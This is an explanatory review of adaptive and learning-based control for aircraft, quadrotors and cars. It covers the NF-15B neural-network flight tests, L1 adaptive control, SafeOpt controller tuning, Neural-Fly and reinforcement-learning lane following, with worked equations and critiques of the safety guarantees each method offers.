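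### Formation flying with a jammed tail surface

The NF-15B used its two horizontal tail surfaces, called stabilators, for both pitch and roll. To simulate damage, engineers froze the left one either at its normal position for level flight or two or four degrees away from it. Moving the stick fore and aft then produced half the expected pitching moment, and the aircraft rolled more than it pitched.

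Two pilots flew in formation with an F-18 at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, moved away from their assigned position and then returned to it. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 count as Level 1, 4 to 6 as Level 2, and 7 to 9 as Level 3. They also rated any tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and sustain it, again with higher numbers being worse. The table gives the ratings for precise tracking reported by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes. In cells with two numbers, the first is for pitch and the second for roll.

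| Left stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Handling, adaptation off | Handling, adaptation on | Oscillation, adaptation off | Oscillation, adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4, then 3 | 4, improving to 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4/7 | 4 | 2/4 |
| −2 degrees | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 degrees | B | 3 | 4/7 | 2 | 2/5 |
| −4 degrees | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
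| −4 degrees | B | 3 | 4/4 | 2 | 2/2 |

Adaptation made pilot B's handling ratings worse for every position of the jammed surface, and the roll rating fell to Level 3 twice. Pilot A saw a clear benefit at −2 degrees, where the aircraft felt less sluggish. A harder task, keeping a gunsight on a target in a 3 g turn, also gave mixed results. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that, with the surface frozen at its normal position, adaptation improved pilot A's rating for acquiring the target from 5 to 3. But pilot A also noticed a tendency to oscillate that was absent without adaptation. At −2 degrees, adaptation worsened pilot B's pitch rating for precise tracking from 2.5 to 6.

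To find the cause of the roll oscillations, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a linear model and changed them one at a time. In the −2 degree case, most of the oscillation came from a weight of 0.33 that fed roll commands into the pitch channel. Setting it to zero restored a normal roll response, but the aircraft then pitched more when the pilot rolled. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.5 also restored the response, with no apparent drawback. The adaptation law never made that change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating.

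The pilots also adapted. Pilot A found the aircraft hard to fly with the first jammed surface, but rated the same failure much better on a later flight, still without the network. During formation flying, the pilots unconsciously began moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll. These diagonal inputs made it harder to tell how much the network had helped. They also made pitch and roll vary together, which weakened the excitation.

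### Stability margins and weights that kept changing

Adaptation worked better when engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The canards normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft about neutrally stable, but engineers could multiply that movement by a negative number to make the canards destabilise the aircraft. According to Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, with a multiplier of −1.5 and no adaptation, the control loop would have become unstable if its gain had fallen by about 18%. Adaptation raised that limit to about 44%. It also raised the phase margin, which measures how much extra lag the loop can tolerate, from 17 to 46 degrees.

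Bosworth calculated these margins with the weights frozen at their average values, but the weights kept changing in flight. The pilot tested the aircraft by moving the stick back and forth faster and faster, and the large errors at high frequency caused further learning. When the pilot repeated the test, one weight reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely afterwards, but the loop gain had risen, which reduced the margin at high frequencies. Bosworth points out that the adaptation law did not measure stability margin, so it would respond only once the aircraft began to oscillate. The controller could drift towards that point while reducing its tracking error, although unlike the MH-96 it was not designed to operate there.

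### The redesigned network

Burken and colleagues traced part of the problem to the choice of inputs. One input to the network, the baseline correction U_dd, came from the same errors as the learning signal Z. The two usually had the same sign, so their product kept pushing one weight in the same direction and increased the gain. A delay of 50 to 63 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer also meant that quick stick movements caused errors that no weight could remove, so the weight kept growing.

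The redesigned version, called Gen2a, no longer used U_dd as an input. It had one dead zone per axis, where the earlier version had a separate one for each input. For roll, it ignored errors below two degrees per second. It also slowed learning when the inputs were large:

Ĝ = G/(1 + B_aᵀRB_a)

The matrix R set how strongly each input reduced the learning rate. Each update also shrank every weight slightly, so that weights the controller did not need would approach zero.

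With the left stabilator frozen at its normal position, the average pilot rating for precise formation flying (lower is better) was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the earlier network and 3 with Gen2a. In a separate banking manoeuvre, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with the earlier network, and 7 with Gen2a. Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive pilot rating would need more data. The roll-rate errors are stronger evidence than the ratings, but the engineers had revised the design after studying this failure, so the results are weak evidence of how it would handle failures they had not seen.

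### Restrictions that made the flights acceptable

The network ran on a single research computer, with no duplicate to check it against, so the quadruple-redundant flight computers had to treat its output as potentially wrong. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues list the conditions under which the network could operate, including altitudes of 15,000 to 35,000 feet, speeds of Mach 0.55 to 0.95 and angles of attack between −4 and 12 degrees. If the aircraft went outside these limits, the flight computers automatically returned to the conventional control laws.

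Simulations showed that these limits would trigger too late if the network suddenly commanded a large, sustained movement. In one pitch-up case, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll case, the monitor did not trigger at all.

Engineers therefore added a floating limiter, a moving window around the network's command. The command could change at full speed inside the window. The window moved slowly, so the network could build up the large, steady correction that a jammed surface required. If the command reached the edge, the limiter slowed it and stopped the network's learning. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the conventional controller took over. The limiter reduced the simulated 10.5 g peak to about 2.3 g.

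To test this protection, engineers simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a false command half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. They generally did not fly a test if any run put more than 80% of the design limit load on the structure. In flight, pilots had three ways to disengage the system, and controllers on the ground checked each setting before the crew selected it. Pilots also kept a greater distance than usual when flying in formation, in case the system disengaged unexpectedly. Bomben and colleagues report that the limiter caused this a few times during aggressive flying.

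### Simpler controllers on the F/A-18

The F-15 controller had many weights, dead zones and limits to tune. In 2011, NASA flew three simpler designs on a modified F/A-18. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, describes a basic version with essentially one adaptive parameter each for pitch and roll. In piloted simulations, it corrected errors of the form its model assumed. When the pilot moved the stick quickly, or the error had another form, it adapted too far, drove the control surfaces to their rate limits and became unstable.

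The next version slowed and damped the adaptation. With constants combined, its law for roll has the form

dθ/dt = Γ/(1 + Np²) × (ep − νp²θ)

Here θ is the adaptive parameter, p is the roll rate and e is the error from the reference model. Γ sets the speed of learning, N reduces that speed during fast rolls, and ν sets how strongly the law pulls θ back towards zero. The most complex version added a parameter for disturbances that were not proportional to the aircraft's rotation about the same axis, such as pitching caused by roll commands.

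Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues tested the designs with a simulated fault that made roll commands pitch the aircraft (*Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*). The most complex version improved handling from Level 2 to Level 1, and performance generally improved with each addition. After ten research flights, NASA reported that a much simpler controller had produced benefits similar to those on the F-15. It also reported several harmful interactions between pilot and controller, for which engineers identified fixes. An adaptive controller can compensate for damage and still change how the aircraft flies in annoying ways, so Hanson, Schaefer and Burken proposed a separate scale for rating these nuisance effects.

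The engineers had tuned these controllers for a single flight condition, 240 knots at 25,000 feet. The flights showed that a simple law could adapt to several faults at that speed and altitude. They did not show whether the same settings would work during a fast descent or a landing.

### L1 adaptive control and its critics

Fast learning corrects errors sooner, but it can send rapid, oscillating commands to the control surfaces. L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced in the 2000s, is meant to avoid this trade-off. It estimates disturbances very quickly but passes the resulting command through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes. The designer chooses the filter to suit the actuators and the delays in the loop. In 2010, NASA flew an L1 controller on a remotely piloted scale model of a jet transport. Harris (2017) proposed adding an L1 controller to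 a conventional one on small uncrewed aircraft.

A simple example shows both the method and the main objection to it. Suppose the motion x follows dx/dt = −ax + u + θx, where a is positive and known, θ is unknown, and the controller wants to keep x at zero. L1 control runs a predictor with an estimate θ̂:

dx̂/dt = −ax̂ + u + θ̂x

A fast adaptation law adjusts θ̂ to keep the prediction x̂ close to x. The command should cancel θ̂x, but only at the speed ω that the filter allows:

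du/dt = −ω(u + θ̂x)

According to the predictor, u + θ̂x equals dx̂/dt + ax̂. Substituting this and integrating gives, apart from a constant set by the starting values,

u = −ωx̂ − ωa∫x̂ dt

The formula no longer contains the estimate θ̂. Since fast adaptation keeps x̂ close to x, the controller behaves almost like an ordinary one with two fixed gains, ω and ωa. If those gains were applied to x itself, the loop would be stable when ω exceeds θ − a. For example, if a is 1 and θ could be as high as 5, ω must be greater than 4.

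Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley used this kind of argument to conclude that adaptation is unnecessary in L1 control, at least for linear systems whose full state the controller can measure. Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and other researchers in adaptive control also argued that the filter weakens tracking and that very high learning rates cause other problems. Supporters stress that L1 control comes with bounds on the error while it is still adapting, and that the filter lets engineers set robustness separately from the speed of estimation. The algebra is consistent with both advantages, but it suggests that a fixed controller could provide much of the same benefit with less software to verify. Testing this would require comparing L1 control in flight with a fixed controller that has equivalent gains, rather than with a poorly performing baseline.

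### What routine service would require

The F-15 and F/A-18 flights showed that a piloted jet can fly while its controller's parameters change many times a second, and that this adaptation can improve handling after some simulated failures. On the F-15, Bomben and colleagues also found that adaptation did not harm handling when no failure was simulated, and that sensor noise did not disrupt learning.

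The flights did not show that the method handles unforeseen damage. Bomben and colleagues write that the tuning they needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". Even the floating limiter on the F-15 used different settings for different types and sizes of simulated failure. After real damage, the aircraft would have to identify the failure first or use one setting for every case.

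Switching off the adaptive controller would also be a weaker fallback on a damaged airliner. In the F-15 tests, disengaging the experiment returned the pilot to an undamaged aircraft with a proven controller. After real damage, the conventional controller might no longer be able to control the aircraft, and a sudden switch to it could make the situation worse. An applicant for certification would therefore have to show that the adaptive controller was safe to keep using, or that the conventional one could still fly the damaged aircraft.

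Engineers lacked accepted ways of verifying adaptive controllers. Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues explain that the usual measures do not apply to these controllers because they are nonlinear by design, and propose measures based on the aircraft's inputs and outputs instead. Schaefer and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the FAA had not certified an adaptive controller for any commercial aircraft.

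## Quadrotors that tune their own controllers without crashing

NASA's adaptive controllers changed their parameters many times a second in response to errors during the flight. Engineers can also tune a controller in separate trials. The vehicle flies a short manoeuvre with fixed gains, a computer scores the flight, and an algorithm picks the gains for the next one. Every trial deliberately explores, but the algorithm has time to check the proposed gains against a safety limit before the vehicle tries them. Researchers have run several such experiments on quadrotors, small helicopters with four rotors, which are cheap to repair and can crash in an empty room without hurting anyone.

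The usual algorithm is Bayesian optimisation, which needs only settings to vary and a score to measure, not a model of the vehicle. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) reports that the method typically tunes a few to several tens of settings, far fewer than the weights in a deep neural network. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used the method on real hardware and dates the first to 2007, when researchers tuned a robot's gait.

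### Predicting the score of an untried setting

The algorithm uses a Gaussian process to predict the score of each untried setting. The designer first chooses a kernel, a formula k(a, a′) for how closely the scores at two settings a and a′ should agree. If the trials so far gave the scores y, the prediction μ and its variance s² at a setting a are

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(a)

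Here k(a) lists the kernel values between a and each setting already tried, K holds the kernel values among the tried settings, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

After one trial, each matrix is a single number. Suppose that trial scored 1.0, the noise variance is 0.01 and k(a, a) is 1. The table shows the formulas' results for three settings, with a range of two standard deviations either side.

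| Kernel value between this setting and the tried one | Predicted score | Range | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the tried setting itself) | 0.99 | ±0.20 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | ±0.34 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | ±1.21 | −0.42 |

If scores below 0.50 are dangerous, the lower bound rules out the setting with a kernel value of 0.8. Its predicted score is well above the limit, but one trial leaves that prediction too uncertain.

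Ordinary Bayesian optimisation does not use the lower bound. One common version tests the setting with the highest upper bound, μ + βs, where β sets the width of the range. This finds good settings in few trials because it favours settings whose performance is still uncertain, but some of these make the vehicle unstable.

### The SafeOpt loop

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, changed the rule for choosing the next trial. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, works as follows:

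1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to all the scores so far, and compute a lower bound l(a) and an upper bound u(a) for each setting.
3. Add a setting a′ to the safe set if some setting a already in the set satisfies l(a) − L·d(a, a′) ≥ h. Here h is the safety threshold, d is the distance between the settings, and L is the most that the score can change per unit of distance.
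4. Within the safe set, pick out the settings that might be the best, and those that might let the set grow if they scored as high as their upper bound.
5. Of all these, test the setting with the widest gap between its bounds, add the score to the data and return to step 2.

The rule in step 5 usually starts by testing settings at the edge of the safe set, where the uncertainty is greatest, and moves towards the best settings as the set stops growing. If the algorithm tested only the settings likely to perform best, the safe set would stay small, and the algorithm might settle on a mediocre setting because it had never established that better ones were safe. Testing only at the edge would waste trials on settings that are safe but perform poorly.

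SafeOpt cannot jump over a dangerous region. If gains of 1 and 3 are safe but a gain of 2 would crash the vehicle, SafeOpt never reaches 3 when it starts at 1, even if 3 is the best setting. Sui and colleagues therefore prove only that SafeOpt comes close to the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point.

SafeOpt was first tested on random functions, film ratings and recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, not on vehicles. It very rarely chose anything below the safety threshold, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimisation quickly did.

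### One step with numbers

Suppose an engineer is tuning one gain and assumes that the score changes by at most 2 per unit of gain. Trials at a gain of 1.0 have given a lower bound of 0.75 on the score, which is 0.25 above the safety threshold of 0.50. For the score to fall by 0.25, the gain would have to change by at least 0.25/2 = 0.125, so every setting from 0.875 to 1.125 counts as safe.

The algorithm might next test 1.125. If the new lower bound there is 0.70, the margin is 0.20 and the safe set grows by another 0.10, to 1.225. If the bound is instead 0.52, the set grows by only 0.01 in that direction. The steps therefore shrink as the vehicle approaches the limit.

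This calculation depends on the assumed rate of 2. If the true rate is 4, the score at 1.125 could be as low as 0.75 − 4 × 0.125 = 0.25, which is half the threshold. SafeOpt would have classed that setting as safe, and a bad flight would be the first sign of the mistake. With the correct rate, the first step would have been 0.0625. An engineer who is unsure of the rate can assume a much higher one, but tuning then takes more trials. At a rate of 20, the first step is 0.0125, a tenth of the original.

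### Thirty flights with a small drone

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They dropped the separate rate L, which they regarded as one more number to tune. Instead, they counted a setting as safe if the Gaussian process's lower bound for that setting, with β = 2, was above the threshold. The method still assumed smoothness, but only through the kernel.

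The drone had to move one metre and settle within a five-second trial, while overhead cameras tracked it. The controller computed the desired pitch angle u from two gains:

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v

Here x is the drone's position, r is the target and v is the speed. Separate controllers handled the other directions. The score penalised position error, speed, tilt, rotation and large commands. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 pairs of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, a range that deliberately included positive gains that were certain to crash the drone. The algorithm started with both gains at −0.4, which made the drone stable but slow to settle. The researchers assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could make a large difference to the score.

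None of the 30 trials fell below the safety threshold. The first few tested gains very close to the starting pair, later trials spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones clustered around the best pair. The tuned controller made the one-metre move quickly and smoothly, though the researchers plotted the improvement but did not quantify it. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with both gains at 0.1, which makes the drone unstable.

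Thirty flights show that the loop works on a real machine with an unknown onboard controller and time delays, but they are weak evidence about how often it fails. If the trials had been independent and equally risky, 30 without a violation would still be compatible with a violation rate of almost 10% per trial, at 95% confidence. The threshold also applied to the overall score, on the reasoning that an unstable flight would score badly, but a flight can score well on average and still briefly swing into a wall.

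Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, dealt with that last problem by modelling each safety limit separately from performance. One limit might be the drone's smallest distance from an obstacle during the flight. A setting must satisfy every limit before the drone tries it. They also added flying speed as an input to the kernel, so that flights at one speed provide some information about which gains are safe at a similar speed, and the algorithm doesn't have to start tuning there from nothing.

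### What the guarantee requires

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial stays above the threshold, where δ is chosen by the designer. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on the risk of each step, because δ limits the risk over the entire series of trials, however long it lasts.

The guarantee is still weak by vehicle standards. If δ is 0.01, up to 100 of 10,000 drones that each tuned themselves could be expected to violate the limit at some point. Over 30 five-second trials, or 2.5 minutes of flying, a 1% chance is equivalent to 0.24 violations per hour, about 240 million times the aircraft target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures. Not every violation would be catastrophic, and the hourly rate falls if the trials continue, but they would have to continue for ten million hours for it to reach 10⁻⁹.

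A designer could simply choose a smaller δ. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a formula for β that, when the model has the right noise level, simplifies to

β = B + √(2 ln(1/δ) + C)

C depends on the kernel and the settings tried, and grows with the number of trials. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how strongly and rapidly the score varies relative to the kernel. If B = 10 and we ignore C, β is 13.0 when δ = 0.01. For the 2.5 minutes of trials to meet the aircraft target, δ would have to be about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which would raise β to 16.9. The range around each prediction would be only 30% wider, and a larger C would make the difference smaller.

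So in theory, δ can be made very small with surprisingly little drawback. But the proof assumes that B, the kernel and the noise model are correct, and in practice the designer has to guess B. A guarantee of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ means little unless the designer is equally sure of all three and of the safe starting point.

Fiedler and colleagues also found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of, including the one on the AR.Drone, had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb such as β = 2. The formula can give ranges so wide that the safe set never grows, but the proof doesn't hold without it. To test the effect, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times in simulation on one function, with a correct limit on its slope. The table shows how many runs tested at least one unsafe setting.

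| How the researchers set β | Runs with a violation, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with δ = 0.01 and the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula with δ = 0.01 and the true norm | 0 |

A δ of 0.01 allows about 100 such runs. The method did better than required with the right norm and 13 times worse with the wrong one. The function was artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about drones. In a related test on 100 functions, the range for β = 2 failed to contain the true function in an average of 2,727 out of 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The β = 2 shortcut therefore rarely failed for some functions and failed most of the time for others, and a designer who does not know the function cannot tell which kind it is.

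### Attempts to repair the guarantee

Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because the safe set may then stop growing immediately, and nobody knows how large is large enough. Engineers know such things as how far a drone may tilt or how quickly its motors respond, but there is no accepted way to turn this knowledge into a norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) therefore concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they depend on B.

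*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) removes the need to guess B by presenting an algorithm that estimates an upper limit on the norm from data. The paper includes a proof of safety that covers both the estimation and the tuning, although the proof still depends on assumptions.

Fiedler and colleagues took the norm out of the safety rule altogether. In their version, called LoSBO, a setting a′ is safe if some tested setting a with measured score y satisfies

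y − E − L·d(a, a′) ≥ h

E is the largest possible measurement error. The true score at a is at least y − E, and the true score at a′ can be at most L·d lower than at a, so it is still at or above h. If a trial at 1.0 measures 0.80 and the error is at most 0.05, the true score is at least 0.75, which gives the same step of 0.125 as before. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which safe setting to try next, but errors in it can only waste trials. If L and E are right, safety is certain rather than just probable.

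L is easier to discuss with an engineer than a norm is, because it describes how sensitive the vehicle is to a setting. But L is still an assumption, and checking it by experiment beforehand would require trials that would themselves have to be safe. LoSBO fails on the example with a true rate of 4, just as SafeOpt does. Stenger and colleagues report that Menn and colleagues have since applied LoSBO to the lateral controller of a car.

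### Tuning in a protected area before release

A developer can reply that the drone doesn't have to tune itself near people. With offline learning, it can tune itself in a netted hall, and the engineers can freeze the best gains and test them before the product goes on sale. A safety violation in the hall breaks a propeller, and a rule of thumb such as β = 2 is a sensible way to limit that damage.

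The reply is good, but it also weakens the case for using SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues point out that when a crash only means a failed run, a few crashes may be worthwhile, because bolder exploration can lead to a better controller. They recommend a different kind of algorithm for such cases, and Stenger and colleagues describe several. A crashed flight may give no usable score, so some methods assign it a fixed penalty, while others enter a pessimistic made-up score to steer later trials away. Another approach limits the number of failures allowed. SafeOpt is most useful where a crash would be expensive but would not kill anyone.

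The protected area also has to resemble the place where the vehicle will work. Gains tuned in still air may be poor in gusts, and settings found safe with new motors may be unsafe with worn ones. The original SafeOpt cannot account for these changes, because it assumes a fixed function and never removes a setting from the safe set. Stenger and colleagues review methods for functions that change over time. Some build the expected rate of change into the Gaussian process, and others discard old data when the predictions no longer match new data. With either approach, the vehicle would have to keep exploring after release, when a failed trial could hurt somebody.

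### Neural-Fly: learned features and a few changing coefficients

Wind changes too quickly for a series of trials. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, split the learning in two. Before the flight tests, a neural network learned features of the air's effect on a drone that hold in any wind. In flight the network stayed fixed, and the controller adjusted only the coefficients that combine its outputs:

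f̂ = φ(x) â

Here f̂ is the estimated force of the air on the drone, â contains the coefficients, and φ(x) contains the features, which the network computes from speed, attitude and motor commands. The controller subtracts f̂ when it computes its next command.

The training data came from a 2.6 kg quadrotor flying a random path in a wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology, for two minutes in each of six steady winds from zero to 6.1 metres per second. These 12 minutes of flight produced 36,000 data points, and training took five minutes on a desktop computer. Training used a second network to reduce how much the first network's features depended on the wind, so that the coefficients held the information about the wind instead.

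In flight, the onboard computer ran the controller 50 times a second, adjusting the coefficients based on both the drone's position error and the error in the predicted force. O'Connell and colleagues prove that the control loop is exponentially stable without assuming persistent excitation, so the drone learned from its normal flight without making test movements.

They compared controllers on a figure-of-eight course 2.5 metres wide, which the drone flew six times in each wind. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) and L1 adaptive control both estimate the unexplained force directly, without learned features.

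| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, with an integral term but no fast adaptation | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly's adaptation without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with features from a different drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
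| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including winds twice as strong as any in its training data. Most of the improvement over the nonlinear controller came from fast adaptation rather than the learned features. At 12.1 metres per second, adaptation without learned features cut the error from 21.6 to 11.2 centimetres, and adding them cut it to 8.7. The features helped more when the wind kept changing, reducing the error from 12.1 to 6.9 centimetres. Outdoors, with satellite positioning and wind of up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 centimetres.

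The drone, which was 85 centimetres wide, also flew through gates 110 centimetres wide, with a minimum clearance of about 10 centimetres. The wind in those flights was either steady at 3.1 metres per second or varied around that speed. At 12.1 metres per second, the mean error on the figure-of-eight would have used up most of the clearance, and the largest error on a lap is bigger than the mean. Neural-Fly does not enforce a limit on position the way SafeOpt enforces a threshold on the score. Its stability proof concerns how the tracking error behaves over time and does not rule out hitting a gate.

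Still, dividing the learning this way suits a vehicle in service. The random flying took place in the wind tunnel, before the adaptive controller was used, and only a few coefficients change in flight. They enter the force estimate in a known way, and checking every combination the drone might reach is much easier for them than for the weights of a whole network.

### Safe sets when the disturbances are random

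SafeOpt treats randomness as noise in the score. With a drone in turbulence, the same gains can produce a safe flight one minute and a crash the next, so a single flight cannot show that a setting is safe. Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, extended the idea of a growing safe set to this case. They model the motion as

dX = b(X, u) dt + a(X, u) dW

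where b is the predictable part of the motion, u is the control, and a sets the strength of the random disturbance dW. Their method knows neither a nor b in advance. It flies the same control repeatedly and estimates where the vehicle is likely to be at each moment. From this it works out the probability that the vehicle is inside the safe region, and the probability that it finishes close enough to the start for another trial. The second condition matters because a drone that is safe but stuck on a roof cannot continue the experiment.

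The method then extends both estimates to untried controls, with a lower bound on each, much as SafeOpt does. Among the controls whose lower bounds are at least 1 − ε for safety and 1 − ξ for the return, it picks the most uncertain one. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every control chosen this way meets both requirements, provided that at least one safe control is known at the start and the dynamics are smooth enough. The width of the bounds again depends on a limit on a norm. The researchers suggest overestimating this limit if necessary and accepting slower exploration, the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues considered unworkable.

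The safety probability applies to each moment separately. If ε is 0.1, the vehicle has at least a 90% chance of being inside the region at any given time, but its chance of leaving the region at some point during the run can be higher than 10%.

The proof also requires a lot of data. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the number of controls to test grows at most with the cube of the desired accuracy, and the number of runs per control at most with its ninth power. Halving the permitted uncertainty could therefore take eight times as many controls and 512 times as many runs of each. These are worst-case figures, and a real system might need far fewer runs, but a drone with a 15-minute battery is poorly suited to collecting so much data.

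Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on a point moving inside a square with strong random disturbances in one area. They ran 1,000 rounds at each of several safety levels. In the results below, the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual probability of staying safe, over 1,000 controls.

| Permitted risk, ε and ξ | Error in predicted safety |
|---|---|
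| 0.1 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| No limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1. It arises because the strictest limit kept the method from exploring most of the controls, and the model's prediction falls back towards zero, which means "unsafe", away from its data. Such errors are on the cautious side, but they show how much a method can fail to learn when it may take only small risks, even in a simulation with two adjustable directions.

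Brogat-Motte and colleagues left tests on physical systems to future work. By September 2026, Stenger and colleagues had collected hardware studies including safe tuning of quadrotors, motor drives, a rotating pendulum and legged robots. Most practical applications still fixed β at a value such as 2 or 3. The reviewers consider this useful caution that often invalidates the guarantee, and they cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which wrong Gaussian process settings led to safety violations. A month later, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* still listed safety during controller tuning as an important research direction.

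## Cars that learn by driving

A full-size car needs protection from crashes while it learns. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) relied on a safety driver. Their car, a 500-kilogram, two-seat electric Renault Twizy, learned by trial and error to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. They call this the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a real car. In 2007, other researchers had already used simpler reinforcement learning to train a car to follow a GPS path in an area without obstacles.

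### Eleven training episodes on a private road

The car had one camera on its roof. A small neural network used each image, along with the current speed and steering angle, to set a new steering angle and a target speed. A conventional controller then worked the throttle to reach that speed. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The total reward therefore depended on how far the car travelled without help.

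The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), trains two networks. The actor, π, chooses the command. The critic, Q, estimates how much reward will follow from a command a in a situation s, and the algorithm adjusts it towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the reward for the current step, s′ is the next situation, and γ, set at 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The value of d is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise, so an intervention removes all future reward. If the car earns 10 points per step, driving on forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 points, while a command that leads to an intervention after three steps is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The algorithm adjusts the actor towards commands that the critic scores highly, so the actor gradually stops choosing commands that soon lead to an intervention.

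To explore, the car added noise x to the actor's commands:

x(t+1) = x(t) + θ(μ − x(t)) + σε(t)

The random number ε changes at every step, σ sets its strength, and θ sets how quickly the noise returns to its average μ. The resulting noise makes the steering wander instead of jumping. Stronger noise covered more situations but was harder for the safety driver to anticipate, so Kendall and colleagues had to balance the information gained against the driver's comfort.

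One version of the network received the image as raw pixels, while the other received a short list of numbers from a second network, which learned to compress the image during five episodes of random driving. The table gives the best result for each version, with two simple controllers for comparison.

| Controller | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Interventions in the test | Metres per intervention |
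|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | None | None | None | 34 | 7.35 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | None | None | 11 | 22.7 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 | 143.2 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 | No intervention |

The best version completed the whole road alone after driving less than the road's length in training. Its 15 minutes of training exclude the time the researchers had already spent using a driving simulator to choose the learning rate, the noise and the rule for ending an episode. The test also covered only 250 metres. Even if interventions were equally likely everywhere on the road, driving that far without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 12 interventions per kilometre.

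### The safety driver's two jobs

When the safety driver pressed a pedal, turned the wheel or hit the emergency stop, the intervention kept the car on the road and also signalled a mistake to the algorithm. The researchers therefore needed no map, lane sensor or formula for good driving to calculate the reward. If an episode ended for another reason, such as to let another vehicle use the road, the driver could delete it so that the algorithm did not learn from it.

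The car must move slowly for the driver to have time to end a trial that goes wrong. Suppose a trial command points the car 5 degrees away from the direction of a lane that leaves 85 centimetres of free space on each side. At 10 km/h the car takes about 3.5 seconds to reach the edge, which is enough time for an attentive driver to respond. At 100 km/h it takes about 0.35 seconds, and the car may have left the lane before the driver's hands move. In dense traffic there is even less space, and other people may brake or swerve in response to the trial before the driver can end it.

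Kendall and colleagues point out that interventions become rarer as the car improves, which weakens the training signal. The version that learned from raw images needed 35 episodes. If a better car needed help only once every 1,000 kilometres, collecting 35 more interventions would take 35,000 kilometres of driving, with exploratory noise in the steering and a driver watching throughout.

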